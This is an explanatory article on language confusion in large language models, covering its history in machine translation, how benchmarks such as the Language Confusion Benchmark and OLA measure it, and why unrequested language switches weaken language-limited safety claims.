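# Language confusion and unrequested language switching in the outputs of language models

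## What is language confusion, and why does it matter for safety claims?

Language confusion is a fault in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes in a language that the user did not ask for and the context does not call for. For example, a user might ask a question in Arabic and get a fluent, perhaps even correct, answer in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues named the fault in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) and built a test set for it, the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages.

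A model can use the wrong language for a whole response (full-response confusion), for one or more lines (line-level confusion), or for a single word (word-level confusion). Marchisio and colleagues give a real example of each. Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct answered a Japanese request for a short article on rowing exercise entirely in English. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B answered a Chinese question about the everyday uses of oil with a list that began in Chinese, switched to German halfway through the first item, and continued in German. Cohere's Command R wrote a primary-school lesson on digital citizenship in Korean but put the English word "would" in the middle of a sentence.

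### How one model writes many languages

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one of the more likely tokens at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the process for the next token.

All the model's languages share that one vocabulary. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) gave a Google model a single list of 250,000 word pieces for 101 languages. This design allows a Russian piece to follow a Japanese one. The model stays in one language because training has made pieces from other languages improbable at that point in the text, but sometimes one is still probable enough to be picked. Marchisio and colleagues traced the candidates at each step of a Chinese answer from Command R. At one step,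 the English word "called" was the third most likely candidate, with a probability of 22%, and the sampler picked it.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the web, where English far outweighs nearly every other language. In instruction tuning, it trains further on example requests with good answers, so that it responds to a question rather than merely continuing it. The model learns its many languages in pretraining, but instruction tuning strongly influences which one it answers in, and examples written almost entirely in English can make it more likely to answer in English.

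### What the term covers

Many people who speak two languages mix them on purpose, within a conversation or within a sentence. Linguists call this code-switching, and it is not an error. Japanese writers use the Latin letters "AI" in Japanese sentences, so a model that does the same has written normal Japanese. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), which presents a filter for wrong-language tokens, describes legitimate code-switching as natural and often necessary, and checks whether the filter suppresses it. *SASFT* (2025) calls language confusion "unexpected code-switching", but it is clearer to keep "code-switching" for the human practice and "language confusion" for the model's fault.

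Bad writing in the right language is also a separate problem. An answer to a German question shows language confusion if it is in English, however polished, but not if it is in clumsy German. Some mistakes by mT5 show how similar the two problems can be. Xue and colleagues had the model answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage. Some of its faulty copies changed only the case ending of a Russian noun, while others turned the Spanish "seis años" into "six years". Both break the rule of the task, but only the English answer is in the wrong language. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five leading models to translate between English and some 200 other languages, and found that output in the correct language was not always a good translation.

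Judging whether an answer is in the wrong language requires knowing the expected language. Marchisio and colleagues used two settings in which the expected language is easy to identify. In the monolingual setting, the user writes in Turkish, for example, and implicitly asks for an answer in Turkish. In the cross-lingual setting, the user writes in one language and explicitly asks for another, as when an English prompt ends with "Reply in Turkish." A model can handle one setting much better than the other. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, kept every line in the expected language in 98.9% of its monolingual answers and 92.4% of its cross-lingual ones.

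Many real prompts fit neither description. *OLA* (2026) deals with users who mix languages in the prompt without naming the one they want, so the model has to infer it from context. Reasoning models write out a reasoning trace before the final answer, and they may reason in one language and answer in another. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) therefore scored the trace and the answer separately.

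### Forerunners in machine translation

Language confusion is older than chatbots. Most early neural translation systems handled a single pair of languages, which becomes unwieldy for a company that offers a hundred languages. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one model on many pairs, with one shared vocabulary. A single marker at the start of the input indicated the output language. The model could also do zero-shot translation, which means translating between two languages that were never paired in its training data. For example, after training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, it could translate Portuguese into Spanish.

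Under this arrangement, only one marker indicated the output language, and the system did not always follow it. *Effective Strategies in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Ha, Niehues and Waibel, 2017) described a "language bias problem", in which a first word in the wrong language makes the following words more likely to be in that language too. In the paper's basic German-to-French system, this problem affected 9.7% of sentences.

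Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, used the term "off-target translation" for output in a wrong target language, and that name stuck. They trained a model on about 55 million sentence pairs in 100 languages, every pair with English on one side, and then tested it on pairs without English, such as French to German. Only 36% of its translations were in the right language, compared with 85% for separate two-language systems that translated into English first and then into the target language. The model copied one French sentence unchanged. It translated another as "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal", which is English with a French article in front and a French ending on one of the verbs.

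*Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022) and *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) both used a language detector to measure the share of translations that were off target, meaning in the wrong language. Surprisingly, the 2023 paper found that translations between two high-resource languages went off target more often than translations in which one language was low-resource, with little text available for training. A lack of training data therefore cannot fully explain the problem.

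*Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) sorted the translations that came out in the wrong language, across twelve translation directions, and found that nearly all were in English or the language of the source sentence. Other languages made up 1.1%, hardly more than the language detector's own error rate of 0.81%.

The same fault appeared outside translation when Xue and colleagues trained mT5 to answer questions in English and then tested it in other languages. The model usually switched to English for a token or two and then switched back, sometimes within a word. In one case, it began the Russian word for "chloroplast" in Latin letters and finished it in Cyrillic. Xue and colleagues called this "accidental translation". Their intuition was that the model saw only English answers during this last stage of training, so other languages grew steadily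 less probable until English was the most likely answer to anything. They did not measure those probabilities, but the explanation suggested mixing a little multilingual text into the training. When they did this, at one part in a hundred, the rate of faulty copies fell by more than 70% in the two smaller versions of the model, where accidental translation had been most common.

Language confusion closely resembles off-target translation but is harder to characterize. A translation system receives its target language as an explicit marker, and it mostly failed on language pairs it had not been trained on. A chatbot has to infer the expected language from ordinary text, and it can fail even in a language it writes well. Llama 3 70B Instruct answered entirely in German on only 31% of the benchmark's German prompts, although German has about as much available text as any language after English.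 The term, introduced in 2024, has since caught on. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses it for any response in a language other than the one requested, with defaulting to English as its example. The paper argues that this failure comes before any question of quality, because a model that produces nothing in the requested language leaves nothing in that language to grade.

### Safety claims and the direction of a switch

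A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety evidence is most often test results, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refused. Every test is run in some language, so a developer with results in English, French and German may state that its safety case covers only answers in those three languages. This is an output-side scope claim because it limits the argument by the language of the answers.

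Admitting only users who write in English, French or German does not guarantee that such a claim stays true, because the model may still write in other languages.

The developer also cannot rely on a model to list the languages it supports or to decline tasks it will fail. Mukherjee and colleagues asked their five models, in twenty different wordings, for a list of supported languages. The lists from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 1 to 183 languages. After the researchers checked sample sentences with language identification software, which guesses the language of a text, only English remained on all twenty lists. The five models also seldom declined a task, although the instructions allowed them to. On most tasks they attempted well over 90% of requests, and when they failed, they usually produced something wrong.

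Even a low error rate produces many wrong-language answers at the scale of a popular chatbot. Mukherjee and colleagues applied GPT-4o's benchmark scores of 96 to 98% to the more than two billion queries ChatGPT receives each day, and estimated that over 40 million answers a day are in the wrong language. That figure is probably too high, because the benchmark consists mostly of requests for languages other than English, while much real traffic consists of English prompts answered in English, where GPT-4o made no line-level errors. Still, even a hundredth of the estimate would be 400,000 answers a day.

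How much an unrequested switch matters for safety depends heavily on its direction. Switches into English seem to be more common than switches out of it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested QwQ-32B-preview, a Chinese reasoning model, on a set of mathematics problems and found that it mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts and 0.6% of its answers to English ones. (Some of the English consisted of technical terms, which a Chinese mathematician might also have used.) Mukherjee and colleagues point out that safety testing is overwhelmingly in English, so a model that switches into English is usually switching into the language in which it has been tested most. The harm is to the user, who may be unable to read the answer.

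A model that slips out of English may answer in a language in which nobody has tested its safety. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) reports that when a passage of Hindi was inserted in the prompt, the small model Llama-3.1-8B used Hindi script in 58.2% of its answers to trivia questions from a standard English test set. Its accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, yet it declined to answer about as rarely as before. The other four models in the experiment used Hindi script in at most 1.2% of answers, so the result shows that such switching can happen but is a poor guide to how often it does. The experiment measured accuracy, not harm. A developer with safety results only in English would have no direct evidence about whether those Hindi answers were safe.

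Some switches do not involve English. *SASFT* found unrequested Chinese in the output of five models from three families (Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen), most often when the answer should have been in Thai or Arabic. An output-side scope claim covers a switch only if the model switches to a language on the declared list. English is normally on the list, but if a health service tested its chatbot only in Hindi, its evidence would not cover answers in English or Chinese.

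Automatic filters may not solve this problem, because their accuracy can also depend on language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) built a detector of toxic text from patterns of activity inside two Qwen models, selecting the patterns with English examples. On English text, the detector scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It carried over well to Russian and French, less well to Arabic and Chinese, and worst to Amharic.

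## Which language should the model have used?

The Language Confusion Benchmark uses prompts whose expected response language is easy to identify, but real prompts can be less clear. *OLA*, whose test prompts mix Korean and English, draws on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Among 335 WildChat conversations that mixed the two languages, only 45 specified the language of the answer, and many of those were requests for a translation. In the other 290, the model had to infer which language to use.

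When the user does name a language, the expected language is usually clear, and recent models usually comply. When *OLA* added an explicit language instruction to its prompts, all five models it tested scored close to 100%. But such an instruction rarely applies to every word. A user who asks in English what "Schadenfreude" means wants an English answer with some German in it, so it would be a mistake to count the German word as an error.

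### Prompts that mix languages

In a sentence that mixes languages, linguists call the language that supplies the grammar the matrix language and the one that supplies words or phrases the embedded language. One prompt in *OLA* asks in English about the reason for warming up before exercise, but with the nouns in Korean. The matrix language is English, so under the benchmark English is also the expected language of the response.

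The team checked this rule against people's judgments. Six native speakers, three of each language, marked the language they would expect an answer in, and the team kept the 537 prompts on which at least two of them agreed. For over 92% of the prompts, the annotators said that an answer in the other language would at least make them specify the language next time. In a pilot, people's expectations on writing tasks shifted with the language of the word for the requested text (the English "essay" or its Korean equivalent), and they often disagreed. The team turned those tasks into questions, so the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest cases.

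On the prompts that remained, the models chose the expected language 61 to 86% of the time. Their accuracy depended heavily on the matrix language. When it was Korean, over 99% of answers were in Korean. When it was English and the nouns were Korean, the two strongest models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, answered in English less than a quarter of the time. With Chinese nouns instead, GPT-5.1 answered in English 8.8% of the time. The table gives the share of answers in English to English sentences with Korean nouns, with no guidance, with the matrix-language rule stated in the prompt, and with the rule plus four worked examples.

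| Model | No guidance | Rule stated | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |

All five models can write English, so they fail at choosing the language. A further experiment, in which the models had to choose a language before answering, supports this. Over 92% of the answers were in the language the model had chosen, but it had chosen the wrong one. The choice seems to depend on superficial features of the prompt. The models were more likely to answer in Korean if more of the prompt's characters were Korean or if its last word was.

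In these errors the model switches out of English, whereas the more familiar error is drifting into it. One or two Korean nouns in an English question could therefore lead to an answer that an English-only safety claim doesn't cover.

The English label is open to some doubt. Someone who uses Korean nouns in an English sentence can presumably read Korean and may not mind a Korean answer. The annotators' ratings count against this, but the annotators were rating prompts that GPT-4o wrote, not their own questions. Gemini's 21.7% is good evidence that its guesses differ from people's, but weaker evidence of how many real users would have been annoyed.

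Some outputs are errors whichever language is labelled correct, such as Russian text in an answer to a Korean-English prompt. When the matrix language was Korean, an average of 5.4% of answers contained stray text in a third language at the level of whole sentences, and 2.5% at the level of characters.

*Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context* (Oh, Yoo and Oh, 2025) had already found leading models "highly inconsistent" on English-Korean prompts of the same two kinds: sentences that mix the two languages, and instructions in one language about a text in the other. All three researchers also wrote the later benchmark, with one other co-author, so the two studies are stages of one project and do not independently confirm each other.

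### An instruction in one language about a text in another

If a Korean speaker pastes in an English passage and asks, in Korean, whether an AI wrote it, the answer should be in Korean. If the same person asks for the passage to be made more formal, the result should be in English. *OLA* generalizes from such cases that a model is expected to use the language of the instruction when the task is to understand a text, and the language of the text when the task is to edit or continue it. The annotators largely agreed, and the team built 1,110 prompts on this rule. The five models followed it 58 to 68% of the time.

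The rule works better as a summary of what people usually want than as a definition. One of the templates is a request to draft a reply to an update. The benchmark treats the language of the update as correct, presumably because the person who wrote the update will read the reply. But a user who wanted to check the draft before translating it would write the same prompt and expect a different language.

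Such an answer may also need two languages. A model that has revised a Korean letter for an English speaker may reasonably begin with "Here is the revised draft:" and continue in Korean. The line-level pass rate would fail that answer because it requires every line to be in one expected language. *OLA* used GPT-4o to separate the introductory remark from the letter and scored only the letter. A manual check of 652 of these judgments found five mistakes.

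### Users who change language mid-conversation

People who speak two languages may also switch from one message to the next. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, tested how models respond when they do. They took 182 conversations from MultiChallenge, an English test of whether a model remembers facts and instructions from earlier turns, and translated them into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic with Google Translate. GPT-4o-mini then corrected about 18% of the translated turns. The conversations ran from 3 to 19 turns, and only the user's last message changed language. In one, the user asks in Spanish about sociological problems and sets a limit of four words per theory. The user gets a list in Spanish, then asks the next question in English. The model should still keep to four words per theory, but it is not obvious whether it should answer in Spanish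 or English.

Kim and colleagues tested this on five models that were current in late 2025. The first two columns of figures show how often the model answered in the language of the user's last message. The other three show how often it did the task correctly.

| Model | Followed a switch out of English | Followed a switch back to English | Accuracy, all in English | Accuracy, all in another language | Accuracy after a switch back to English |
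|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% | 71.4% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 40.3% | 37.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% | 15.9% | 11.3% | 11.4% |

Kim and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the models understand the last message equally well but apply different rules about which language to use. GPT-5 replies in the language of that message, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ keep to the language of the conversation so far.

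The claim about ability mostly holds up. Command R+ answered in English every time when the whole conversation was in English, so it was able to use the language. The accuracy figures are a little less stable than the paper suggests. GPT-5 lost about five points after a switch back to English, but it averaged 55% in a second round of tests that added an instruction about language, so some of the loss may be noise. DeepSeek's accuracy after the switch was 12 points lower than in all-English conversations. But it was nearly as low when there was no English at all, which suggests that the language of the earlier turns caused most of the drop, rather than the switch.

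The term "policy" is harder to defend. If Claude's policy were to keep to the established language, it would have stayed in English when the user switched to German, and it almost never did. A preference for the non-English language would explain both columns and fit the results on mixed prompts, but not why Claude followed 81% of switches from Spanish to Arabic and 19% of switches from Arabic to Spanish.

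Gemini's behavior looks even less like a rule and would be better called a tendency. It switched back to English when the user did in 82% of short conversations and 61% of long ones. When Kim and colleagues ran the Spanish-to-English test three times, all three runs agreed on only about 80% of the conversations. In the rest, whether the user got an answer in English was partly a matter of chance.

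Another test makes the policy reading even harder to defend. Kim and colleagues added a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator (a business that builds a product on the model) places before the conversation, with an instruction to always respond in the language of the user's most recent message. The results barely changed. After a switch back to English, Claude went from 7.7% to 7.1%, Command R+ from 0.8% to 0.7%, and GPT-5 from 95.1% to 94.0%.

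Without that instruction, staying in Spanish is a defensible guess about what the user wants, although earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that bilingual users prefer a chatbot that matches their choice of language. With the instruction, the model should answer in English, and a Spanish answer is clearly an error. Claude and Command R+ showed that they could write English, but not that they could follow an instruction about when to write it, at least with this one wording.

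### When the operator and the user disagree

An operator may also want to fix the language of replies. Suppose a bank instructs its chatbot to reply only in English, and a customer writes in Spanish. The bank and the customer would disagree about which language the chatbot should use.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks conflicting instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the product (here, the bank), then the user's. Defaults come last, and context alone can override them. By this ranking, the bank's chatbot should answer in English.

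The wording of the operator's rule still matters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* tells models to follow "the letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking instruction. An operator who wrote "use plain English" was probably thinking of jargon, not of customers who write in Spanish, so answering those customers in plain Spanish might serve the operator better.

The 2025 document's general rules about authority also bear on some of the other hard cases:

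- Quoted text has no authority. If a user pastes in an email that ends "please reply in French" and asks for a summary, French is not the expected language.
- The model's own earlier messages have no authority either. If it slipped into Chinese two turns ago, that is no reason to continue in Chinese.
- A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source if it contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. A user who said "answer in German" and then types a question in English has not clearly withdrawn the request. In doubtful cases, the document tells the model to assume that the earlier context still applies, which favors German.

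These rules describe an aim, and the same document says that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The rules also change. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026, which puts more weight on models' judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A mixed-language prompt that names no language is one such situation. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the new version drops most of the detailed style rules and leaves style more to the user's preferences. A test that relies on the 2025 ranking should therefore cite the 2025 version.

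OpenAI's ranking also does not bind other companies, and a company's rules may not cover all of its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, applies to its mainline, general-access models and says that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

### What a tester has to write down

Claude's answers after a switch back to English score 8% if the tester expects them in the language of the user's last message, and about 92% if the tester expects them in the language of the conversation so far. Neither figure means much unless the tester chose the rule before looking at the answers.

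For each prompt, the tester should at least record the expected language and the reason for it, which may be an instruction, the matrix language, the nature of the task, or the operator's rule. If instructions conflict, the tester should also record which one takes precedence and on whose authority, with the date of any published rules. For conversations, the record has to include the whole history and any system prompt, since either can change the expected language of the last answer.

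Assigning one expected language to each prompt is often too coarse. For a request in Korean to polish an English cover letter, the test record might require English for the letter, allow either language for the opening remark, and permit Korean names and titles throughout. If the model writes a reasoning trace, the tester needs to decide separately whether to expect a particular language there.

*OLA* leaves out prompts when people disagree about which language the model should use. This makes the scores less ambiguous, but it also makes the test easier to grade than real traffic. A benchmark could instead keep these prompts, record how many annotators expected each language, and accept any language that a reasonable share of them expected. If annotators were split between Korean and English, for example, an answer in either language would pass and one in Japanese would fail.

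## How is language confusion measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers use software to detect the language of each answer, because checking thousands of answers in many languages by hand is impractical. Results can vary considerably with the software and the rules for turning its output into a score. Later papers often borrow or adapt the measures used in the Language Confusion Benchmark (LCB).

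### How the benchmark checks an answer

The LCB contains 2,600 monolingual prompts and 4,500 cross-lingual ones. Its 15 languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. Only the monolingual part tests answers in English, because every cross-lingual prompt is an English request for an answer in one of the other 14 languages.

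Some monolingual prompts are questions that people wrote in their own language, such as a Chinese question about cleaning chopsticks. Others are translations from English. For the cross-lingual part, Marchisio and colleagues took English prompts from existing collections and added harder ones of their own, with a median length of 159 words. They put the language instruction at the start of the prompt, at the end, or within the request, as in "Generate an essay in Korean".

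The Language Confusion Benchmark (LCB) excludes prompts whose answers language-detection software would handle badly: requests for code, equations or lists, multiple-choice questions, and questions that a word or two would answer. It also excludes questions on topics such as American national parks and brands, since an English name in a Korean answer could look like an error. The remaining prompts mostly call for ordinary prose, so LCB barely measures language confusion in answers made up of code or short list items.

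Each answer then goes through two checks. The line check splits the answer at its line breaks and runs each line through fastText, a language identification program. A line fails if fastText labels it as a language other than the expected one. Lines of four words or fewer skip this check because fastText is less reliable on them. Such programs turn the words of a text, and short strings of letters within those words, into lists of numbers, add the lists up, and use the total to pick a language (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026, *OpenLID-v3*). According to *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), the standard fastText detector covers 176 languages and was trained mainly on Wikipedia.

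The word check is cruder because standard detectors do not work on single words. For the six languages that do not use the Latin alphabet (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian), it looks for words from an English dictionary. For the others, it looks for characters outside the language's script. The script test catches errors like one Marchisio and colleagues found in a Spanish answer, where the model began "epígrafes" in Spanish and finished it with two Chinese characters.

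### From checks to scores

The benchmark turns the results into a line-level pass rate (LPR), a word-level pass rate (WPR), and a combined figure, the language confusion pass rate (LCPR):

LPR = answers with no wrong-language line ÷ all answers

WPR = answers with neither a wrong-language line nor a stray word ÷ answers with no wrong-language line

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR ÷ (LPR + WPR)

WPR excludes answers that failed the line check, because a line of English in a Korean answer also contains English words and the same error would count twice. LCPR is the harmonic mean of LPR and WPR, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a model answers 1 of 100 Arabic prompts in Arabic and the rest in English, its LPR is 1% but its WPR can be 100%. The ordinary average would then be 50.5%, while the LCPR is about 2%.

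Suppose a model gives 200 answers. Twenty contain a line in the wrong language, and 9 of the other 180 contain a stray word in the wrong language. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. The word-level pass rate (WPR) counts only the 180 answers without a line error, so it is 171 ÷ 180, or 95%. The language confusion pass rate (LCPR), the harmonic mean of the two, is 92.4%, but only 171 of the 200 answers, or 85.5%, have neither error.

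A developer making an output-side scope claim needs that last figure, because either a wrong line or a stray word can make the claim false. Strictly, the figure should count only languages outside the declared list. The LCB does not report the figure, but it can be calculated by multiplying LPR by WPR. GPT-4 Turbo's cross-lingual scores for Japanese were 87.7% for LPR, 95.6% for WPR and 91.5% for LCPR, so about 84% of its answers were clean.

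Marchisio and colleagues also scored each line separately, instead of failing a whole answer for one line in the wrong language. The two methods can give very different scores. In the cross-lingual setting, Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote 53.4% of its lines in the expected language, but only 30.3% of its answers passed as a whole.

Papers also use the same names for different measures. The LCB defines WPR as the share of answers that pass, but *TLPO* (2026), which presents a training method against language confusion, defines it as the share of words that pass. If 100 answers have 200 words each and five of them contain one stray word each, WPR is 95% by the LCB's definition and 99.98% by *TLPO*'s. *TLPO* also reports a "response pass rate", which would be 95% in this example. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) runs fastText on whole answers as well as on lines. A whole answer gets a single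 label, so one foreign line in a long answer may not affect that score.

Scores also vary by chance. When Marchisio and colleagues ran Command R five times on the monolingual prompts, its average WPR stayed between 95.1% and 96.5%, but its WPR for Japanese ranged from 90.7% to 96.0%. Some languages have only 100 monolingual prompts, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

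### The 100-token limit

The Language Confusion Benchmark (LCB) stops each answer after 100 tokens, which is often no more than a paragraph. Chatbots regularly write much more, which gives them more chances to switch languages, and the benchmark misses any switch after the cutoff.

Suppose that each stretch of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of being free of language confusion, independently of the others. An answer of 2,000 tokens has 20 such stretches, so the chance that all of them are free of it is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A model with a 1% failure rate on the benchmark would then fail on about 18% of answers of this length.

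The assumption of independence is only illustrative. If a model chooses its language in the first few words and then keeps to it, nearly all failures happen at the start, and long answers are about as likely as short ones to be free of errors. If wrong-language text makes more of it likely, errors cluster in a few answers, and more answers are free of errors than independence would predict. The risk may instead grow as the answer gets further from the conversation's instructions, in which case 82% would be too optimistic. A score on 100-token answers cannot distinguish these cases, so a developer whose product writes long reports has to test it on long reports.

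The limit also makes comparisons between models slightly unfair, as Marchisio and colleagues acknowledge. A model that splits words into more tokens writes less text before the cutoff, so it has fewer chances to use the wrong language. A model that gives brief answers has the same advantage.

### Language Confusion Entropy

A pass rate does not show how badly an answer failed, because an answer with one French line and an answer that mixes four languages both count as failures. To describe the mixture, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed Language Confusion Entropy in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

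To calculate it, one first detects the language of each line (or each word) and works out the share p(x) that belongs to each language x. The formula then treats expected and unexpected languages differently:

H = − Σ (1 − p(x)) log p(x), summed over the expected languages, − Σ p(x) log p(x), summed over the unexpected languages

The table applies this to four ten-line answers to a German prompt, with German as the only expected language. It uses natural logarithms, and it leaves out languages with no lines because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

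| Languages of the ten lines | Passes the line check? | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 German | Yes | 0 |
| 9 German, 1 French | No | 0.24 |
| 4 German, 2 French, 2 Spanish, 2 Italian | No | 1.52 |
| 10 French | No | 0 |

The entropy distinguishes the second answer from the third, which the pass rate cannot do. But the first and last answers both score zero because each is entirely in one language, even though one of them is in the wrong language.

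This happens in the LCB scores that Chen and colleagues recalculated. None of Llama 2 70B's answers to Korean prompts passed the line check, yet their line-level entropy was only 0.050. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to French prompts had almost the same entropy, 0.051, and 99.3% of them passed. These figures support Chen and colleagues' advice to use their measure alongside pass rates, not in place of them. They also suggest watching for high entropy as a sign that someone is attacking a model, but this would miss an answer written wholly in a language that nobody had tested.

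The entropy score also depends heavily on which languages the tester counts as expected. For cross-lingual prompts, Chen and colleagues count both the language of the instruction and the language requested for the answer. Suppose an English prompt asks for Turkish, and the model returns nine lines in Turkish and one in another language. The entropy is 0.24 if that line is in French but 2.08 if it is in English, because the formula gives a very large weight to an expected language that rarely appears.

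Chen and colleagues sometimes describe the entropy as a measure of the model's uncertainty, but they calculate it from the languages in the finished text, not from the probabilities the model computed while writing. A model could be close to switching languages at every step and still score zero if it never switched.

Across all models and languages, the line-level entropy still tracks LPR closely, with a rank correlation of −0.83 (−1 would mean that the two ranked the results in exactly opposite order). The word-level entropy correlates less strongly with WPR, at −0.50. Chen and colleagues attribute this to WPR counting only English words in some languages, whereas their method labels every word. However, labeling every word also causes problems.

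### Single words and short lines

The next table shows how the LCB's two checks treat some typical errors. The line check gives each line one label, so a foreign word in a long line usually doesn't change the label.

| Error | Line check | Word check |
|---|---|---|
| A whole answer in English to a German prompt | Caught | Not applied |
| The word "would" in a Korean sentence | Usually missed | Caught |
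| The word "would" in a German sentence | Usually missed | Missed |
| A Chinese word in an Arabic sentence | Usually missed | Missed |
| A three-word English heading in a German answer | Skipped | Missed |

Marchisio and colleagues left these gaps because they had observed that when leading models insert single wrong-language words into non-Latin-script text, the words are mostly English, and that such slips are rarer in Latin-script languages. But the LCB's word check would miss the stray Chinese that *SASFT* found in Arabic answers. A high WPR also doesn't show that French or German answers are free of stray English words, because the check can't detect them.

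*Language Confusion Gate* avoided the LCB for other reasons. Some of its prompts call for natural code-switching, and its detector is sometimes wrong. The paper instead counts answers that contain even one character from an unintended script. This catches Chinese in an Arabic answer, but it would also flag "iPhone". To avoid such false alarms, the team kept only translation exercises whose reference translation contains no Latin letters, so any Latin letters in the model's translation are probably a mistake. This works well for translation into languages such as Hebrew or Thai, but it cannot distinguish Spanish from English because both use the Latin script. Few real prompts also come with a reference answer.

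Identifying the language of every word is intractable for all but a very small number of languages, according to *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026). Names and numbers belong to no particular language, related languages share much of their vocabulary, and some words combine two languages, as when a borrowed English verb takes a German ending.

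Chen and colleagues labeled each word with Lingua, a detector they chose for its accuracy on single words. For Spanish prompts, the word-level entropy was between 0.91 and 0.97 for all eight models, including those that nearly always answered in Spanish. For Korean prompts, it was under 0.02 for the four best models. The detector probably mistakes many Spanish words for Portuguese or Italian, since it is unlikely that every model mixes languages in Spanish to almost the same degree. Korean words are easier to identify because of their script. This also weakens their finding that models confuse similar languages more often, at least at the word level, because detectors confuse similar languages too.

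People do not always agree on which language a word belongs to either. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (2016) reports that annotators of a Turkish-German collection argued over whether "leggings" was English or had become a German word. They gave almost 7% of the distinct words more than one language label. Software cannot settle whether "leggings" in a German answer is an error, so the tester needs a list of permitted loanwords.

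Short lines are difficult for a similar reason. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label lines from web pages, then discarded lines under ten characters because identifying their language was not a meaningful task. This is reasonable for testing language detectors, but in a test of a chatbot it would exclude headings, table cells and one-word answers.

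### Related languages, dialects and romanized text

Even full sentences can be ambiguous. Speakers of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian mostly understand one another, and many sentences are correct in more than one of these languages. On sentences from parliamentary debates, Fedorova and colleagues found that their own detector recognized 54% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script, while GlotLID, which covers some 2,000 languages, recognized 32%. A chatbot that wrote such sentences in faultless Serbian would therefore fail about half of its line checks with the first detector and about two-thirds with the second. One detector classed the sentence "Tome se niko ne raduje" ("Nobody's looking forward to that") as Slovenian, apparently because Tome is also a Slovenian name.

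The LCB includes none of these three languages, but it may have a similar problem with Indonesian, which is very close to Malay. In the monolingual setting, GPT-4o scored 94% in Indonesian and at least 97.5% in every other language. GPT-4 Turbo and all four Command models also scored lowest in Indonesian. The models may be worse at keeping to Indonesian, fastText may be labeling some Indonesian as Malay, or both. A speaker of both languages could find out by reading the failed answers.

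Dialects make it hard to decide what counts as one language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that annotators gave conflicting labels to about 3% of the lines that more than one person had labeled, and over half of those conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic. *A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP* (2025) reports that standard and dialectal Arabic were the hardest pair to separate word by word, harder than Spanish and English or Hindi and English. To deal with this, Fedorova and colleagues merged eight Arabic dialects into a single label. This removes many false errors, but a tester using the merged label would not notice if a model answered an Egyptian user in Moroccan Arabic. Developers whose safety results come only from standard Arabic should state this in their safety claims.

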